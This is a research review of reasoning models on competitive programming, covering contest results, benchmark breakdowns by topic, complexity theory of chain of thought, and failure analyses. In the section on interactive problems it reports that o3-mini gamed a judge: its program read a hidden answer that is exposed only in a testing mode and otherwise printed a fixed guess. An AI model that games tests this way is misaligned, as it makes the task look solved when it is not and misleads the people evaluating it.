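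The ratings from 2026 imply that this floor no longer applies to the best reasoning models. They come from different contests and rules than those of 2025, so the percentages are only a rough guide. The rating of 3471 for V4.1-Flash needs particular caution, because *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the model's reasoning, including competitive programming, as comparable to that of top open models such as V4-Pro, which is rated 552 points lower. Much of that gap may come from different contests or effort levels. But even the lower rating implies that a model would solve a sizeable minority of problems rated a little above 3000.

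Newer scores on *LiveCodeBench Pro* itself also suggest this, but don't prove it. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open model GLM-5.2 solved 83.8% of the benchmark on a single attempt and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 78.2%. These scores cover all difficulty tiers, so what they imply about the hard tier depends on how many of the problems were hard. If a third were hard, GLM-5.2 must have solved at least half of those. If only one in thirteen was hard, as the bell curve suggests for the 2025 set, it could have reached 83.8% without solving any hard problems.

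### Graph problems from formal logic

*FormulaOne* (Beniamini, Dor and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, designed to go beyond contest problems. It sets 120 problems about networks of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). Each problem asks for the total weight of all the sets of vertices that have some property. In one, the chosen vertices and the edges between them must not contain a cycle of length four.

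The problems come from monadic second-order logic, a formal language that can describe sets of vertices and edges as well as single ones. Bruno Courcelle proved that any property expressible in this language can be computed by an efficient program if the graph is sufficiently tree-like. So every problem has a solution, unlike River Crossing with six pairs.

The solution is a form of dynamic programming, as in "Group Projects". The program works through the graph a few vertices at a time and keeps a summary of what it has left behind. For an easy property, such as every vertex outside the chosen set having a neighbour inside it, the summary needs only three labels for the current vertices: in the set, outside with a neighbour in the set, and outside with no such neighbour yet. If the program moves past a vertex with the third label, that vertex can no longer gain a neighbour in the set, so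 the program drops that case.

For the harder properties, it is much less obvious what the summary should contain. Beniamini and colleagues work through one solution that needs at least 15 interdependent steps of mathematical reasoning. A typical mistake by the models was to reject a partial solution too early, for example because the chosen vertices looked disconnected even though a later vertex could still have connected them.

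The models had a lot of help. The prompt contained three worked examples, and the software read and traversed the graph, so a model only had to write five functions. The time limits were up to 100 times what a good solution needed. Even so, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved only one problem, with ten attempts per problem. With a single attempt per problem, OpenAI's o3-Pro also solved one and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy solved none, though both combine several attempts internally. All four did much better on a separate set of 100 easier problems of the same type.

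One success in 120 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, so these models' success rate was very close to zero, and the difference between one success and none isn't meaningful. The result is striking because o3 had a Codeforces rating of 2724. Strong contest performance evidently doesn't carry over to problems with this many dependent steps, and the higher ratings of 2026 models may not carry over fully either. But these scores are from mid-2025, two model generations ago, so they can't show where the limit is now. No standard model was tested, so they also can't show whether reasoning models had a lead on these problems.

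### From just short of bronze to first place

OpenAI's results in live contests show how quickly the difficulty that reasoning models can handle rose. At the 2024 IOI, its system placed in the 49th percentile, just short of bronze. In 2025, its entry finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants, under the same five-hour sessions and limit of 50 submissions per problem. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025), the entry was an ensemble of general-purpose reasoning models with no training specifically for the olympiad. At the ICPC World Finals that autumn, OpenAI solved all twelve problems, which no human team managed. GPT-5 solved eleven, and an experimental model solved the last one after nine submissions.

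The AtCoder World Tour Finals are a harder test because the field is a dozen of the world's best contestants. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) notes that OpenAI's models weren't good enough to compete in the algorithm division in 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's system won a seven-hour exhibition match in that division.

AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists five problems, worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. No human solved the third or fifth problem, so the runner-up's 4,300 points must have come from the other three. OpenAI sponsored the event, but AtCoder set the problems, and its judge applied the same all-or-nothing rule to everyone.

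The last two problems are the best evidence against a fixed ceiling. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said they were significantly harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. In tests on earlier contests, the system had usually solved everything within an hour. This time, both problems were still unsolved after two hours and several attempts, but the system solved one after about three hours and the other later. The contestant Psyho, who had beaten OpenAI's model in a different division in 2025, said the AI is no longer completely helpless when it doesn't find a solution quickly, as The Decoder reports.

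Long reasoning is only one of several things behind these results. Minaiev described the AtCoder system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small controlling program that lets it use more computation during the contest. The system could submit repeatedly and see each verdict. He said his team couldn't have solved most of the problems six months earlier, which suggests that the newer model mattered a lot. But OpenAI hasn't published how many attempts the system made in private or how the model does on a single attempt, so nobody outside the company can say how much each part contributed. The same is true of the 2025 ensembles.

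### Taking NVIDIA's olympiad result apart

NVIDIA published much more about its system. In August 2026, Ficek and colleagues ran it on the IOI problems during the contest, before the problems became public. It scored 535.4 points out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant and 361.12 for the lowest gold medal. The run was unofficial, and the organisers didn't supervise it. The system had the same time limits as the contestants, no internet access and 50 submissions per problem, but it used up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 processors. Ficek and colleagues say that the system and the contestants didn't have equal resources.

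They had developed the method on the previous year's problems, and the models' scores on those problems show what each stage added. They tested a small model, Nano-CC, which uses 3 billion parameters per token, and a large one, Ultra-CC, which uses 55 billion. A gold medal in 2025 required 438.3 points.

| Stage, IOI 2025 | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one attempt | 130 | 273 |
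| After fine-tuning, one attempt | 280 | 304 |
| After reinforcement learning, one attempt | 291 | – |
| Ten submissions chosen from up to 200 attempts | 361 | 344 |
| Five such rounds, with feedback | 468 | 502 |

NVIDIA fine-tuned both models to imitate reasoning traces from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This more than doubled the small model's score but added only 31 points to the large model's, which was much higher to begin with. Reinforcement learning added 11 points to the small model's score, and NVIDIA didn't use it on the large model because of the cost.

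Reinforcement learning may bring only small gains on very hard problems. In each training step, the small model made 16 attempts at a problem and learned from the difference between those that passed and those that failed. If all 16 fail, the model has no difference to learn from. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem fails all 16 attempts 85% of the time, so it learns little from the problems furthest beyond its ability. This could limit what the model can learn through training. Training it to imitate a stronger model avoids this limit, but requires that a stronger model exist.

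Making many attempts and using feedback account for about half of the small model's total improvement and 198 of the large model's 229 points. In each round, the system wrote up to 200 programs, grouped similar ones and submitted one from each of ten groups. The next round's prompt included the judge's subtask scores and three earlier programs.

Feedback seems to have mattered mainly because submissions were limited. The large model would have scored 505 points without feedback if it could have submitted 200 independent programs per problem and kept its best score on every subtask. In five rounds with feedback, it scored 502 using only 50 submissions.

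For the live contest, NVIDIA also prioritized the number of attempts over the quality of each one. It used a compressed version of the large model that ran 3.7 times as fast but scored 52.8% on a single attempt at the 2025 problems, down from 59.4%. In the last round, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem instead of 200, and NVIDIA ranked them by running them on test inputs the model had generated. These additions may not have been decisive. In five later runs on the 2026 problems, the standard method averaged 522 points, with a range from 495 to 546, so it would usually have beaten the best human too.

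None of these stages isolates the effect of longer reasoning, because the models wrote long traces at every stage and fine-tuning changed both how they reasoned and what they knew about contest problems. Comparing two of the models NVIDIA considered as teachers suggests that length alone doesn't determine the score. GLM-5.2 scored 66.0% on the 2025 olympiad with about 86,000 tokens per answer, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 55.3% with about 120,000.

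### Which ceilings moved, and for whom?

The best systems can now solve even the hardest problems that the IOI, the ICPC and AtCoder's finals have recently set, but some systems still fail on some of them. On the 2025 ICPC problems, NVIDIA's large model solved an average of 9.6 out of 12 after two rounds of feedback, and three more rounds added nothing. Ficek and colleagues suggest that the ICPC's pass-or-fail verdicts give a model less information than the IOI's subtask scores. OpenAI had already solved all twelve problems, so the two or three that NVIDIA's model missed were not beyond reasoning models in general.

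Models have improved less at carrying out long procedures in text. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, the leading models tested in 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8, needed to run code to stay accurate at large depths. This limit matters less in a contest that lets contestants run code, such as the IOI, than on a benchmark that bans tools.

It is much less clear how the lead over standard models changed, because there are almost no comparable 2026 results for standard models. OpenAI, NVIDIA and AtCoder had no reason to enter a standard model in a contest they expected it to lose. Even in their benchmark comparisons, Ficek and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro and V4-Flash only at maximum thinking, although both models can answer with thinking off.

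If standard models still score near zero on these problems, the reasoning models' lead has grown from nothing to almost their entire score. That seems likely for single attempts, since thinking adds 33 points for DeepSeek-V4 on *LiveCodeBench*, which is much easier. But standard models have also improved. Running V4-Pro with thinking off on the problems that NVIDIA used would take little compute and show how far behind they are.

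## Which kinds of problem gain most and least?

In tests from early 2025, reasoning helped most with combinatorics and least with problems that depend on a single clever observation. In a 2026 benchmark with a newer model, the gains were similar in every category, and part of the earlier pattern is based on very few problems. In early comparisons, the gains were also small on tasks that score the quality of a program's solution instead of marking it pass or fail.

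### Knowledge, logic and observation

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues sort contest problems by what makes them hard for a person. A knowledge-heavy problem is much easier for a contestant who already has the right template or theorem, and the remaining work is writing long, fast and correct code. In one example, the contestant is given two strings of zeros and ones and must find the smallest number of digits to change in the shorter string so that it appears inside the longer one. Comparing the strings at every position is too slow when they have a million digits, but the fast Fourier transform, a standard method for multiplying polynomials quickly, counts the mismatches at all positions at once.

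A logic-heavy problem, such as "Group Projects", can be solved by careful step-by-step derivation. An observation-heavy problem depends on one non-obvious insight, and the program is short once that insight is found.

Experts tagged each problem with its topics, about two and a half on average, and each topic belongs to one of three groups: logic, knowledge or observation. Logic includes combinatorics and dynamic programming, and knowledge includes segment trees and other data structures. Observation includes game theory, greedy problems (find a rule for which the best-looking choice at each step is always right) and constructive problems (build any object with the required properties). The boundaries are loose, and binary search is listed under observation even though the analysis of the results treats it as logic-heavy.

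### An observation-heavy problem: Colouring Game

In Codeforces problem 1704F, "Colouring Game", Alice and Bob play on a row of up to 500,000 cells, each red or blue. Alice picks two neighbouring cells, at least one of them red, and paints both white. Bob then does the same, but at least one of his two cells must be blue. They take turns, and whoever cannot move loses. A program must determine within one second who wins if both play perfectly.

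Each player's best move is to paint over a red-blue pair, because this also removes one of the opponent's cells. Such moves remove one cell of each colour, so a player who starts with more cells stays ahead and wins. If the numbers are equal, whoever takes the last red-blue pair wins, because both players then have the same number of cells left to use up one at a time and the opponent has to start.

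In the row RBRB, Alice wins by taking the middle pair, which leaves no red cell next to a blue one. In RBBR she loses, because there are two separate pairs and Bob takes the other one after her move.

Neighbours of the same colour divide the row into alternating stretches, and taking a pair from a stretch leaves two shorter ones. The Sprague–Grundy theorem, the standard tool for such games, gives a stretch of length n the value

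G(n) = mex { G(i) ⊕ G(n − 2 − i) : i = 0, …, n − 2 },

where ⊕ is the bitwise operation XOR and mex means the smallest whole number, counting from 0, that is not in the set. Lengths 0 and 1 have the value 0, and lengths 2 to 6 have the values 1, 1, 2, 0 and 3. With equal numbers of red and blue cells, Alice wins unless the XOR of all the stretches' values is 0. RBRB is one stretch with the value 2, so she wins. RBBR is two stretches with the value 1 each, and 1 ⊕ 1 = 0.

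Filling in this table up to length 500,000 takes more than 10¹¹ steps, far too many for one second. The solution is to calculate the first few hundred values and notice that they repeat every 34 from length 100 at the latest. The problem statement contains no clue to this period. Once it is known, the program needs only a short table and fits in twenty lines.

A model that can run code can find the pattern as people do, by printing small cases. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues list this among the benefits of tools for o4-mini-high. Without tools, a model has to work out the table in its trace or remember it. Game theorists know this sequence as Dawson's Kayles, so for anyone who recognises it, the problem is closer to a knowledge-heavy one.

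### Gains by topic in early 2025

Zheng, Cheng and colleagues compared ratings by topic for two matched pairs: DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off and on.

| Topic | Group | Problems | Average rating of problems | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics | Logic | 62 | 2423 | Largest for both pairs, nearly 1,400 points for DeepSeek |
| Segment trees | Knowledge | 38 | 2629 | About 700 points for DeepSeek |
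| Other data structures | Knowledge | 101 | 2108 | About 500 points for Claude |
| Greedy | Observation | 163 | 1708 | Small |
| Constructive | Observation | 120 | 1849 | Small |
| Game theory | Observation | 27 | 1900 | Nearly the smallest for DeepSeek, a loss for Claude |

The paper plots 95% intervals for these gains but doesn't give their values. Based on the rating formula, the 27 game theory problems, which vary widely in difficulty, give an interval of roughly 450 to 500 points either way. The method narrows this a little by pulling estimates toward typical ratings. Claude gained only 188 points overall, so chance could easily have made an ordinary gain in game theory look like a loss. The greedy result is more certain because its 163 problems give an interval of under 200 points either way.

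The gains at the top of the table have a different weakness because these topics also have the hardest problems. A solver with V3's overall rating of 557 would have about a 1 in 150,000 chance of solving an average segment-tree problem. V3's failures there provide almost no information about its true rating, so the estimate defaults to the typical value built into the method. R1 needs only a few successes on such problems to get a high rating. Even so, its 700-point gain on segment trees is smaller than its overall lead of 885 over the original V3.

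The same thing may have happened with o4-mini-high. It was above grandmaster level (2400 on Codeforces) only in segment trees, dynamic programming and combinatorics, the three topics with the highest average difficulty. The model may really be best at these topics. But if success rates fall more slowly with difficulty than the rating formula predicts, a model will solve more very hard problems than expected, and its rating will be too high.

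Ratings by contest type suggest that reasoning helps with observation, since R1's lead over the March 2025 version of V3 was largest in first-division rounds, which demand original insights. It led by 510 points there, compared with 376 in second-division rounds, which often need a creative trick, and 340 in third-division rounds, which mostly reward standard techniques. The lead was smallest, at 209 points, in rounds that combine the first and second divisions.

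Zheng, Cheng and colleagues ask whether the gains on greedy and constructive problems are small because long reasoning is inherently limited on such problems or because models are not yet good enough to benefit from it.

### Interactive problems in 2026

Li and colleagues published results by category for three on/off pairs. The gains below are in percentage points of pass@1.

| Category | Problems | DeepSeek-V3.2, off | DeepSeek-V3.2, on | Gain | Gain, Qwen3-32B | Gain, Qwen3-14B |
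|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 35 | 13.1% | 37.7% | 24.6 | 10.3 | 5.7 |
| Data structures | 76 | 9.5% | 29.5% | 20.0 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| Bit | 45 | 13.8% | 33.8% | 20.0 | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| Greedy | 69 | 15.9% | 34.5% | 18.6 | 9.9 | 5.2 |
| Mathematics | 125 | 13.1% | 31.4% | 18.3 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Search | 113 | 16.5% | 34.0% | 17.5 | 8.9 | 6.1 |
| Graph | 88 | 13.9% | 29.5% | 15.6 | 9.7 | 4.0 |

Game problems ranked near the bottom by gain in 2025, but now gain the most for two of the three pairs and the second most for the other. Greedy problems rank in the middle or near the top. Mathematics problems gain the least for both Qwen models.

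The evidence that game problems gain more than the rest is weak. There are only 35 game problems, so DeepSeek-V3.2's gain on them could be off by about 15 points either way. In log-odds, data structure problems gain as much as game problems (1.4), and the smallest gain in any category is about 1.0. The evidence is stronger that all seven categories gained substantially, by amounts too similar to rank.

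Much of the apparent contradiction over games arises because the two benchmarks define the label differently. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a game-theory problem has two players, and the program usually has to say who wins. In *InteractBench*, a "Game" problem is one in which the program must succeed against the worst replies that the rules allow the judge to give. A search that halves the remaining possibilities whatever the judge replies is a simple example, and it doesn't depend on a repeating pattern like the one in "Colouring Game". The greedy labels also differ, because in *InteractBench* the program commits to one step at a time and learns from the judge's reply whether it can continue.

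Zheng, Cheng and colleagues count interactive problems as observation-heavy, which puts all of *InteractBench* in that group. Yet thinking raised DeepSeek-V3.2's overall pass rate on the benchmark from 14.8% to 33.2%. Either reasoning helps with observation, or the group is too mixed to support a general conclusion.

The models differ as well. DeepSeek-V3.2 is almost a year newer than R1, and some earlier reasoning models handled interactive problems strangely. One such problem, from a 2025 ICPC championship, required the program to reconstruct a hidden expression with up to 500 queries. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues found that o3-mini-high wrote a program that looked for the expression in its input, where it appears only in a special testing mode, and otherwise printed a fixed guess. In another attempt, the model reasoned for less than a minute and wrote a program that handled only the smallest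 case.

Even newer models differ in how prone they are to such failures. Programs that stalled without completing the exchange with the judge made up 40% of GPT-OSS-120B's failures in *InteractBench*, compared with 2% of DeepSeek-V3.2's with thinking on. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS-120B sometimes mistakes an interactive task for an ordinary one. A model's low score in a category can therefore have little to do with the ideas needed to solve the problems.

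The different labels and the small number of game-theory problems are enough to explain the reversal on games, but not why greedy and constructive problems gained so little in 2025. Newer models may have improved on those problems, but DeepSeek-V3.2's results come only from interactive problems, so they can't confirm it.

### Results by algorithm

Two other benchmarks break results down by algorithm, but neither has a matched pair. *AlgBench* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 3,000 new problems, each requiring exactly one of 27 algorithms. The prompt names the algorithm, and the model must carry it out in text, without running code, and give the final numbers.

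DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored highest on the simplest group of problems, which covers basic techniques such as recursion, answering 92% correctly. It scored about 70% on graph problems and on greedy and similar methods, 49% on a group made up mostly of dynamic programming, and 18% on dynamic programming over trees.

This seems to contradict *LiveCodeBench Pro*, where dynamic programming was one of o4-mini-high's best topics. But *LiveCodeBench Pro*'s ratings account for problem difficulty, while *AlgBench*'s percentages do not. The tasks also differ. In a contest, the model writes the rule for filling in a table and the computer applies it, whereas in *AlgBench* the model has to fill in the table itself, which is more like listing the moves of the Tower of Hanoi than designing an algorithm.

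Sun and colleagues found that models often set up the right method for these problems but dropped it partway, typically after a phrase such as "wait, maybe there is a better solution". The calculations require long runs of numbers and brackets, which models can predict with near certainty. They think reinforcement learning that favours less predictable text discourages models from finishing. Their evidence is that predictable tokens tend to appear close to the changes of plan, which doesn't establish the cause.

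The closest available comparison with a standard model is between two unrelated models. The standard Qwen3-Coder-30B scored 51% on problems about arrays and number ranges and 17% on graphs, while the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 68% and 46%. QwQ's lead is larger on graphs, but it uses about ten times as many parameters per token.

*Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* tests GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 315 Codeforces problems, 15 for each combination of seven topics and three difficulty tiers. It compares a prompt that allows only code with one that asks for a detailed plan and a mathematical proof first. This measures the effect of prompting a model to reason rather than training it to do so. The limit of 2,048 tokens also left little room for reasoning.

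The planning prompt lowered GPT-4o's pass rate from 46.0% to 36.8% and barely changed Claude's, from 62.2% to 63.5%. With that prompt, GPT-4o did worst on greedy problems, at 28.9%. The paper attributes this to GPT-4o committing to a false proof that a simple rule works and then writing a program that follows it. This would fit the small gains on greedy problems in 2025, but the paper gives its full breakdown by topic only for the planning prompt, so it isn't clear whether the prompt lowered the pass rate more on greedy problems than on others.

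With the planning prompt, Claude's pass rate varied little by topic, from 60.0% to 68.9%. On the hard tier it ranged from 20% for dynamic programming to 47% for graphs, a difference of four problems. The programs had to pass at most three public tests, so all these rates are probably too high.

### Problems scored by quality

Some contests set tasks whose best possible answer is unknown and rank programs by how good their answers are. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) collects 40 of these tasks from AtCoder's heuristic contests. In one, the program chooses a fixed number of deliveries from a long list and plans the shortest route it can that visits each pickup point before its drop-off. The benchmark converts a program's rank among the human contestants into a performance figure, usually between 0 and 3,500. The human average is 1,260.

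Each model wrote a program without seeing how well it scored, and got up to four more tries if the program failed to run properly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 833 without thinking and 860 with it, while DeepSeek-V3 averaged 659 and R1 averaged 760. Claude's 27-point gain is too small to mean much, and it did slightly worse with thinking on in the longer contests.

The gaps between unrelated models also shrink. The reasoning model o4-mini-high averaged 841, about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking, although their ratings in *LiveCodeBench Pro* are 1,312 points apart. The two scales differ, but that alone is very unlikely to explain such a large discrepancy. The best reasoning model, o3-high, still reached 1,044, well ahead of every standard model.

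One likely reason for the small gains is that the general approach to these tasks is often well known. Imajuku and colleagues note that results also depend heavily on implementation details and on the program's settings, which contestants tune by running it repeatedly. Reasoning alone is a poor substitute for those runs. When models could revise their programs for four hours and see test scores after each attempt, o4-mini-high rose to 1,520 and the standard GPT-4.1 mini to 1,217. The gap between them grew from 72 points to 303. The two models aren't a matched pair, but the result suggests that reasoning helps more on these tasks when the model has test results to reason about.

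*FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested only reasoning models, so its results can't show a gain over standard ones. It adapted 107 contest problems so that a program scores 0 for matching a trivial solution and 100 for matching an expert's. Human experts averaged 95.4 on a single attempt. Gemini 3.0 Pro averaged 29.4 and GPT-5 Thinking 10.9. The scores date from December 2025, and the models could not run their code.

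More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5 improved from low to medium effort, but its score fell from 15.3 points at medium to 12.6 at high. Each request had a 20-minute limit, which may have cut off some of the longest attempts.

One of the problems is to pack irregular tiles into the smallest possible rectangle. The program has to print the position and rotation of each tile, and GPT-5's programs usually stored the packing in that format too, which makes it awkward to check for overlaps or find free space. About 30% of the programs were invalid, and the rest scored between 20 and 70. Mang and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt, telling the model to store the rectangle as a two-dimensional grid and convert to the required format at the end. Nearly 80% of the programs now scored between 80 and 85. GPT-5 could write a good packing program with the right representation, but it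 seldom used that representation without being told to.

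## Why does reasoning before coding help?

Working through a problem in writing gives a model extra steps of computation and lets it test and discard ideas before committing to a program. Training a model to produce long reasoning traces may also make it better at the problems themselves. Experiments show that the extra steps matter on small artificial tasks. For contest problems, the evidence is mostly indirect and doesn't show how much each cause adds to a score.

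### A fixed number of steps per token

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer passes every token through the same stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps can happen in sequence, however long the prompt is. Each token the model writes is added to the input and starts again at the bottom layer, which gives the model another pass through the stack.

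Suppose a model is given a long list of moves that rearrange five cups in a row, and has to work out where one cup ends up. If it writes down the new order after each move, it only has to apply one move at a time, whereas to answer immediately it has to combine the whole list within its layers.

Theorists describe such limits with complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them. Each class listed below includes the ones before it.

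| Class | Problems that can be solved with |
|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Circuits of fixed depth, built from AND, OR and NOT gates |
| TC⁰ | The same circuits with gates that also take a majority vote |
| NC¹ | Circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length |
| L | A memory that grows with the logarithm of the input length |
| P | A running time that is a polynomial in the input length, such as n² or n³ |

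*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes how the number of tokens a transformer writes before its answer affects what it can compute. In this table, n is the length of the input, and the first row comes from earlier work.

| Tokens before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems in L |
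| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, and some harder problems |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

A machine with 120 states, one for each order of the cups, can solve the cup puzzle, so about n tokens are enough. David Barrington proved in 1986 that the puzzle is as hard as any problem in NC¹. A standard conjecture, unproved when the paper appeared, is that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. If so, no transformer can solve the puzzle for lists of every length without writing something before its answer. A task more familiar to programmers is deciding whether a driver can get from one junction to another in a network of one-way streets. About n² tokens are enough for that, while log n tokens are too few under a similar conjecture.

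In the proof, each token the transformer writes represents one step of a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer. To carry out the next step, the transformer uses its earlier tokens to reconstruct the current contents of the machine's memory. A transformer can therefore simulate t steps of a Turing machine with t tokens. In the other direction, a Turing machine can simulate a transformer that writes t tokens in roughly t² + n² steps.

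These proofs assume an idealised transformer. The precision of its numbers grows slowly with the length of the text, with the number of bits proportional to log(n + t). Each attention head gives equal weight to some earlier tokens and none to the rest. Merrill and Sabharwal also needed a slightly unusual way of rescaling the numbers between layers. The proofs need the last two assumptions only to show what a transformer can do, since the upper limits hold without them.

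In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied transformers whose numbers have a fixed number of bits, which is closer to real hardware. They proved that such a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰ if it answers immediately, and that writing log n tokens first doesn't let it solve anything outside AC⁰. There are so few possible traces of that length that a shallow circuit can check them all in parallel. With T tokens, the transformer can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can, by writing the output of one gate per token. With polynomially many tokens, it can therefore solve every problem that has circuits of polynomial size, a class called P/poly that includes all of P.

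This result allows the transformer to have different weights for each input length, but the advantage of writing tokens no longer depends on a conjecture. No circuit in AC⁰ can tell whether a long string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, while a transformer that keeps a running tally can.

The 2026 survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* reports that essentially all known results still place transformers that don't write out intermediate steps within TC⁰.

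P is also an upper limit. If P and NP are different, no trace of polynomial length is enough to find the largest group of mutual friends in every network. Whether they are different was still an open question in early December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). The limit seldom matters in contests, because the setters choose problems with fast solutions.

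### Training with and without written steps

Li, Liu and colleagues also tested the idea by training small transformers from scratch on four tasks, including a version of the cup puzzle. They trained some models to give only the final answer and others to write the intermediate results first. A control group was trained on the same intermediate results but had to produce them all in one pass, without using its own output as input. This control was needed because training on intermediate results also teaches a model more about the task.

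On the cup puzzle, models without written steps mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing one of five positions, and only the models that wrote the steps solved it well. Another task was to square a number repeatedly, keeping the remainder after division by a prime each time. One layer was enough if the model wrote down each result. Models without written steps did well mainly on adding up numbers modulo 7, which a circuit can do in parallel, though written steps still helped on long lists.

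The benefit was largest on the tasks that are serial in theory. This is direct evidence of cause and effect, since the researchers changed only the training format and whether the model wrote its steps. But they designed the steps, while a model solving a contest problem has to find useful steps itself.

Extra tokens need the right content to help. Li, Liu and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which a model wrote only dots, as many as the working would have needed, and did no better than when it answered directly. Their theory accounts for this because a dot adds no intermediate result to the input. They also cite experiments in which worked examples in the prompt improved a model's answers even when the steps were wrong.

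### From a theorem to a benchmark score

These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but contest statements are only about a page long, so the theorems can't predict a score on *LiveCodeBench*. In the cup puzzle, a model could combine neighbouring moves in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Ten rounds cover 1,024 moves, so the theorems don't rule out a direct answer from a model with several dozen layers on any list that would fit in a prompt.

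They also concern the worst case. A transformer that fails on one input in a million doesn't solve the problem in the theorists' sense, but it would score almost perfectly on a benchmark. And a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

In a contest, the model also submits a program rather than its output. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) mentions a proof that written steps let transformers carry out a class of dynamic-programming algorithms. For a problem such as "Group Projects", however, the judge's computer fills in the dynamic-programming table by running the program. The model's serial work is deriving the rule for the table and tracing small cases, and nobody has shown which complexity class that work belongs to.

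Standard models also write tokens, so the comparison is between fewer steps and more steps. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved that the same idealised transformer can solve strictly more problems with r^(1+ε) steps than with r steps, for any ε > 0 and any reasonable number of steps r that is at least n.

Le and colleagues start from the classical theorem that computers with more time can solve more problems. Applied directly, the theorem shows only that r⁹ steps can solve problems that r steps cannot. They sharpened this result by adding filler symbols to the input, which changes the number of steps relative to the input length. The theorem guarantees that some problems need the longer trace, but designing a contest algorithm may not be one of them.

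When a model generates tokens probably matters, as well as how many it generates. Most of a standard model's output is the program itself, and by the time it starts writing the program, it has largely settled on an algorithm.

### Rejecting an idea before coding

A model can't delete what it has written, so if a standard model starts its reply with the loops of a slow method, the rest of the program has to fit them. A wrong start in a reasoning trace wastes only tokens, because the judge tests only the program in the final reply.

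Running time is often the easiest thing to check. Suppose the input has up to 200,000 numbers and the time limit is one second. Comparing every number with every other takes about 4 × 10¹⁰ steps, or more than a minute. Sorting them takes about 200,000 × log₂ 200,000 ≈ 3.5 million steps. A model can do this arithmetic in a line or two and then look for a method based on sorting.

How much such a search helps depends on how well the model recognises a bad idea. Say that each new idea is right with probability p, and that the model always accepts a right idea but also accepts a wrong one with probability a. If it keeps trying until it accepts something, the chance that it ends with a right idea is

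p / (p + (1 − p)a).

If 20% of a model's ideas are right (p = 20%) and it accepts half of the wrong ones, it ends up right 33% of the time. If it accepts only a tenth of the wrong ones, that rises to 71%. If it accepts every idea, it stays at 20% no matter how long it reasons.

This may partly explain why reasoning helped so little on greedy problems in early 2025. A false greedy rule can work on every small case a model tries, so it is much harder to reject than a slow method. Searching can also do harm, as when the models in *AlgBench* set up the right method and then abandoned it.

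### A slow program to check a fast one

Running code makes wrong ideas easier to catch. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI reports that its model o3 often checks hard-to-verify solutions by writing a second, much slower program that tries every possibility and comparing the two programs' outputs on small inputs.

The paper includes one of these tests. It compares the fast program with the slow one 30 times, using random strings of up to four letters, all a's and b's. The two programs agree every time. If they had disagreed, the test would have printed the input, and o3 would have had a small example of what was wrong.

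All of this relies on code execution, so the example is evidence for reasoning combined with a tool and provides little evidence about models that answer without one.

According to OpenAI, o3 developed this strategy during reinforcement learning, without anyone designing it. For the earlier o1-ioi, people had written a procedure that tested thousands of programs on generated inputs and chose which to submit. On the 2024 olympiad problems, o3 scored 395.64 points out of 600 with 50 submissions per problem, compared with 213 for o1-ioi. But o3 had also received much more training, so the difference doesn't measure the value of checking.

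The Codeforces ratings of o1-ioi give a better measure of how much checking helps. Its rating rose from 1807 to 2092 when OpenAI discarded every program that failed the sample tests in the problem statement, and to 2214 with the full selection procedure. The model stayed the same, so the first 285 points came from a very simple check. The check happened outside the reasoning trace and needs several programs to choose from, but a model that runs the samples before answering should benefit similarly.

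### The mistakes that remain

Reasoning models still submit wrong programs, and the kinds of mistakes they make give some idea of what reasoning does well. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues had olympiad medallists examine 125 rejected submissions by o3-mini, a reasoning model tested without access to tools, and 125 by people with similar ratings.

| Type of failure | o3-mini compared with humans |
|---|---|
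| Error in the logic of the algorithm | 34 more |
| Error in the logic of the implementation | 25 fewer |
| Wrong output on the sample tests | 45 more |

o3-mini's programs almost never crashed. Every mistake in initialising variables or in the input and output format came from a human. Its failures were more often in the idea, and the program then carried out the wrong idea correctly. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues report that a preliminary look at other models suggested the same pattern.

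The design of the comparison exaggerates this contrast. Both groups had the same number of failures, so the group with fewer errors in the code will tend to have more errors in the idea. The people were also chosen for having ratings close to o3-mini's, so if the model writes cleaner code than they do, it must be worse at something else.

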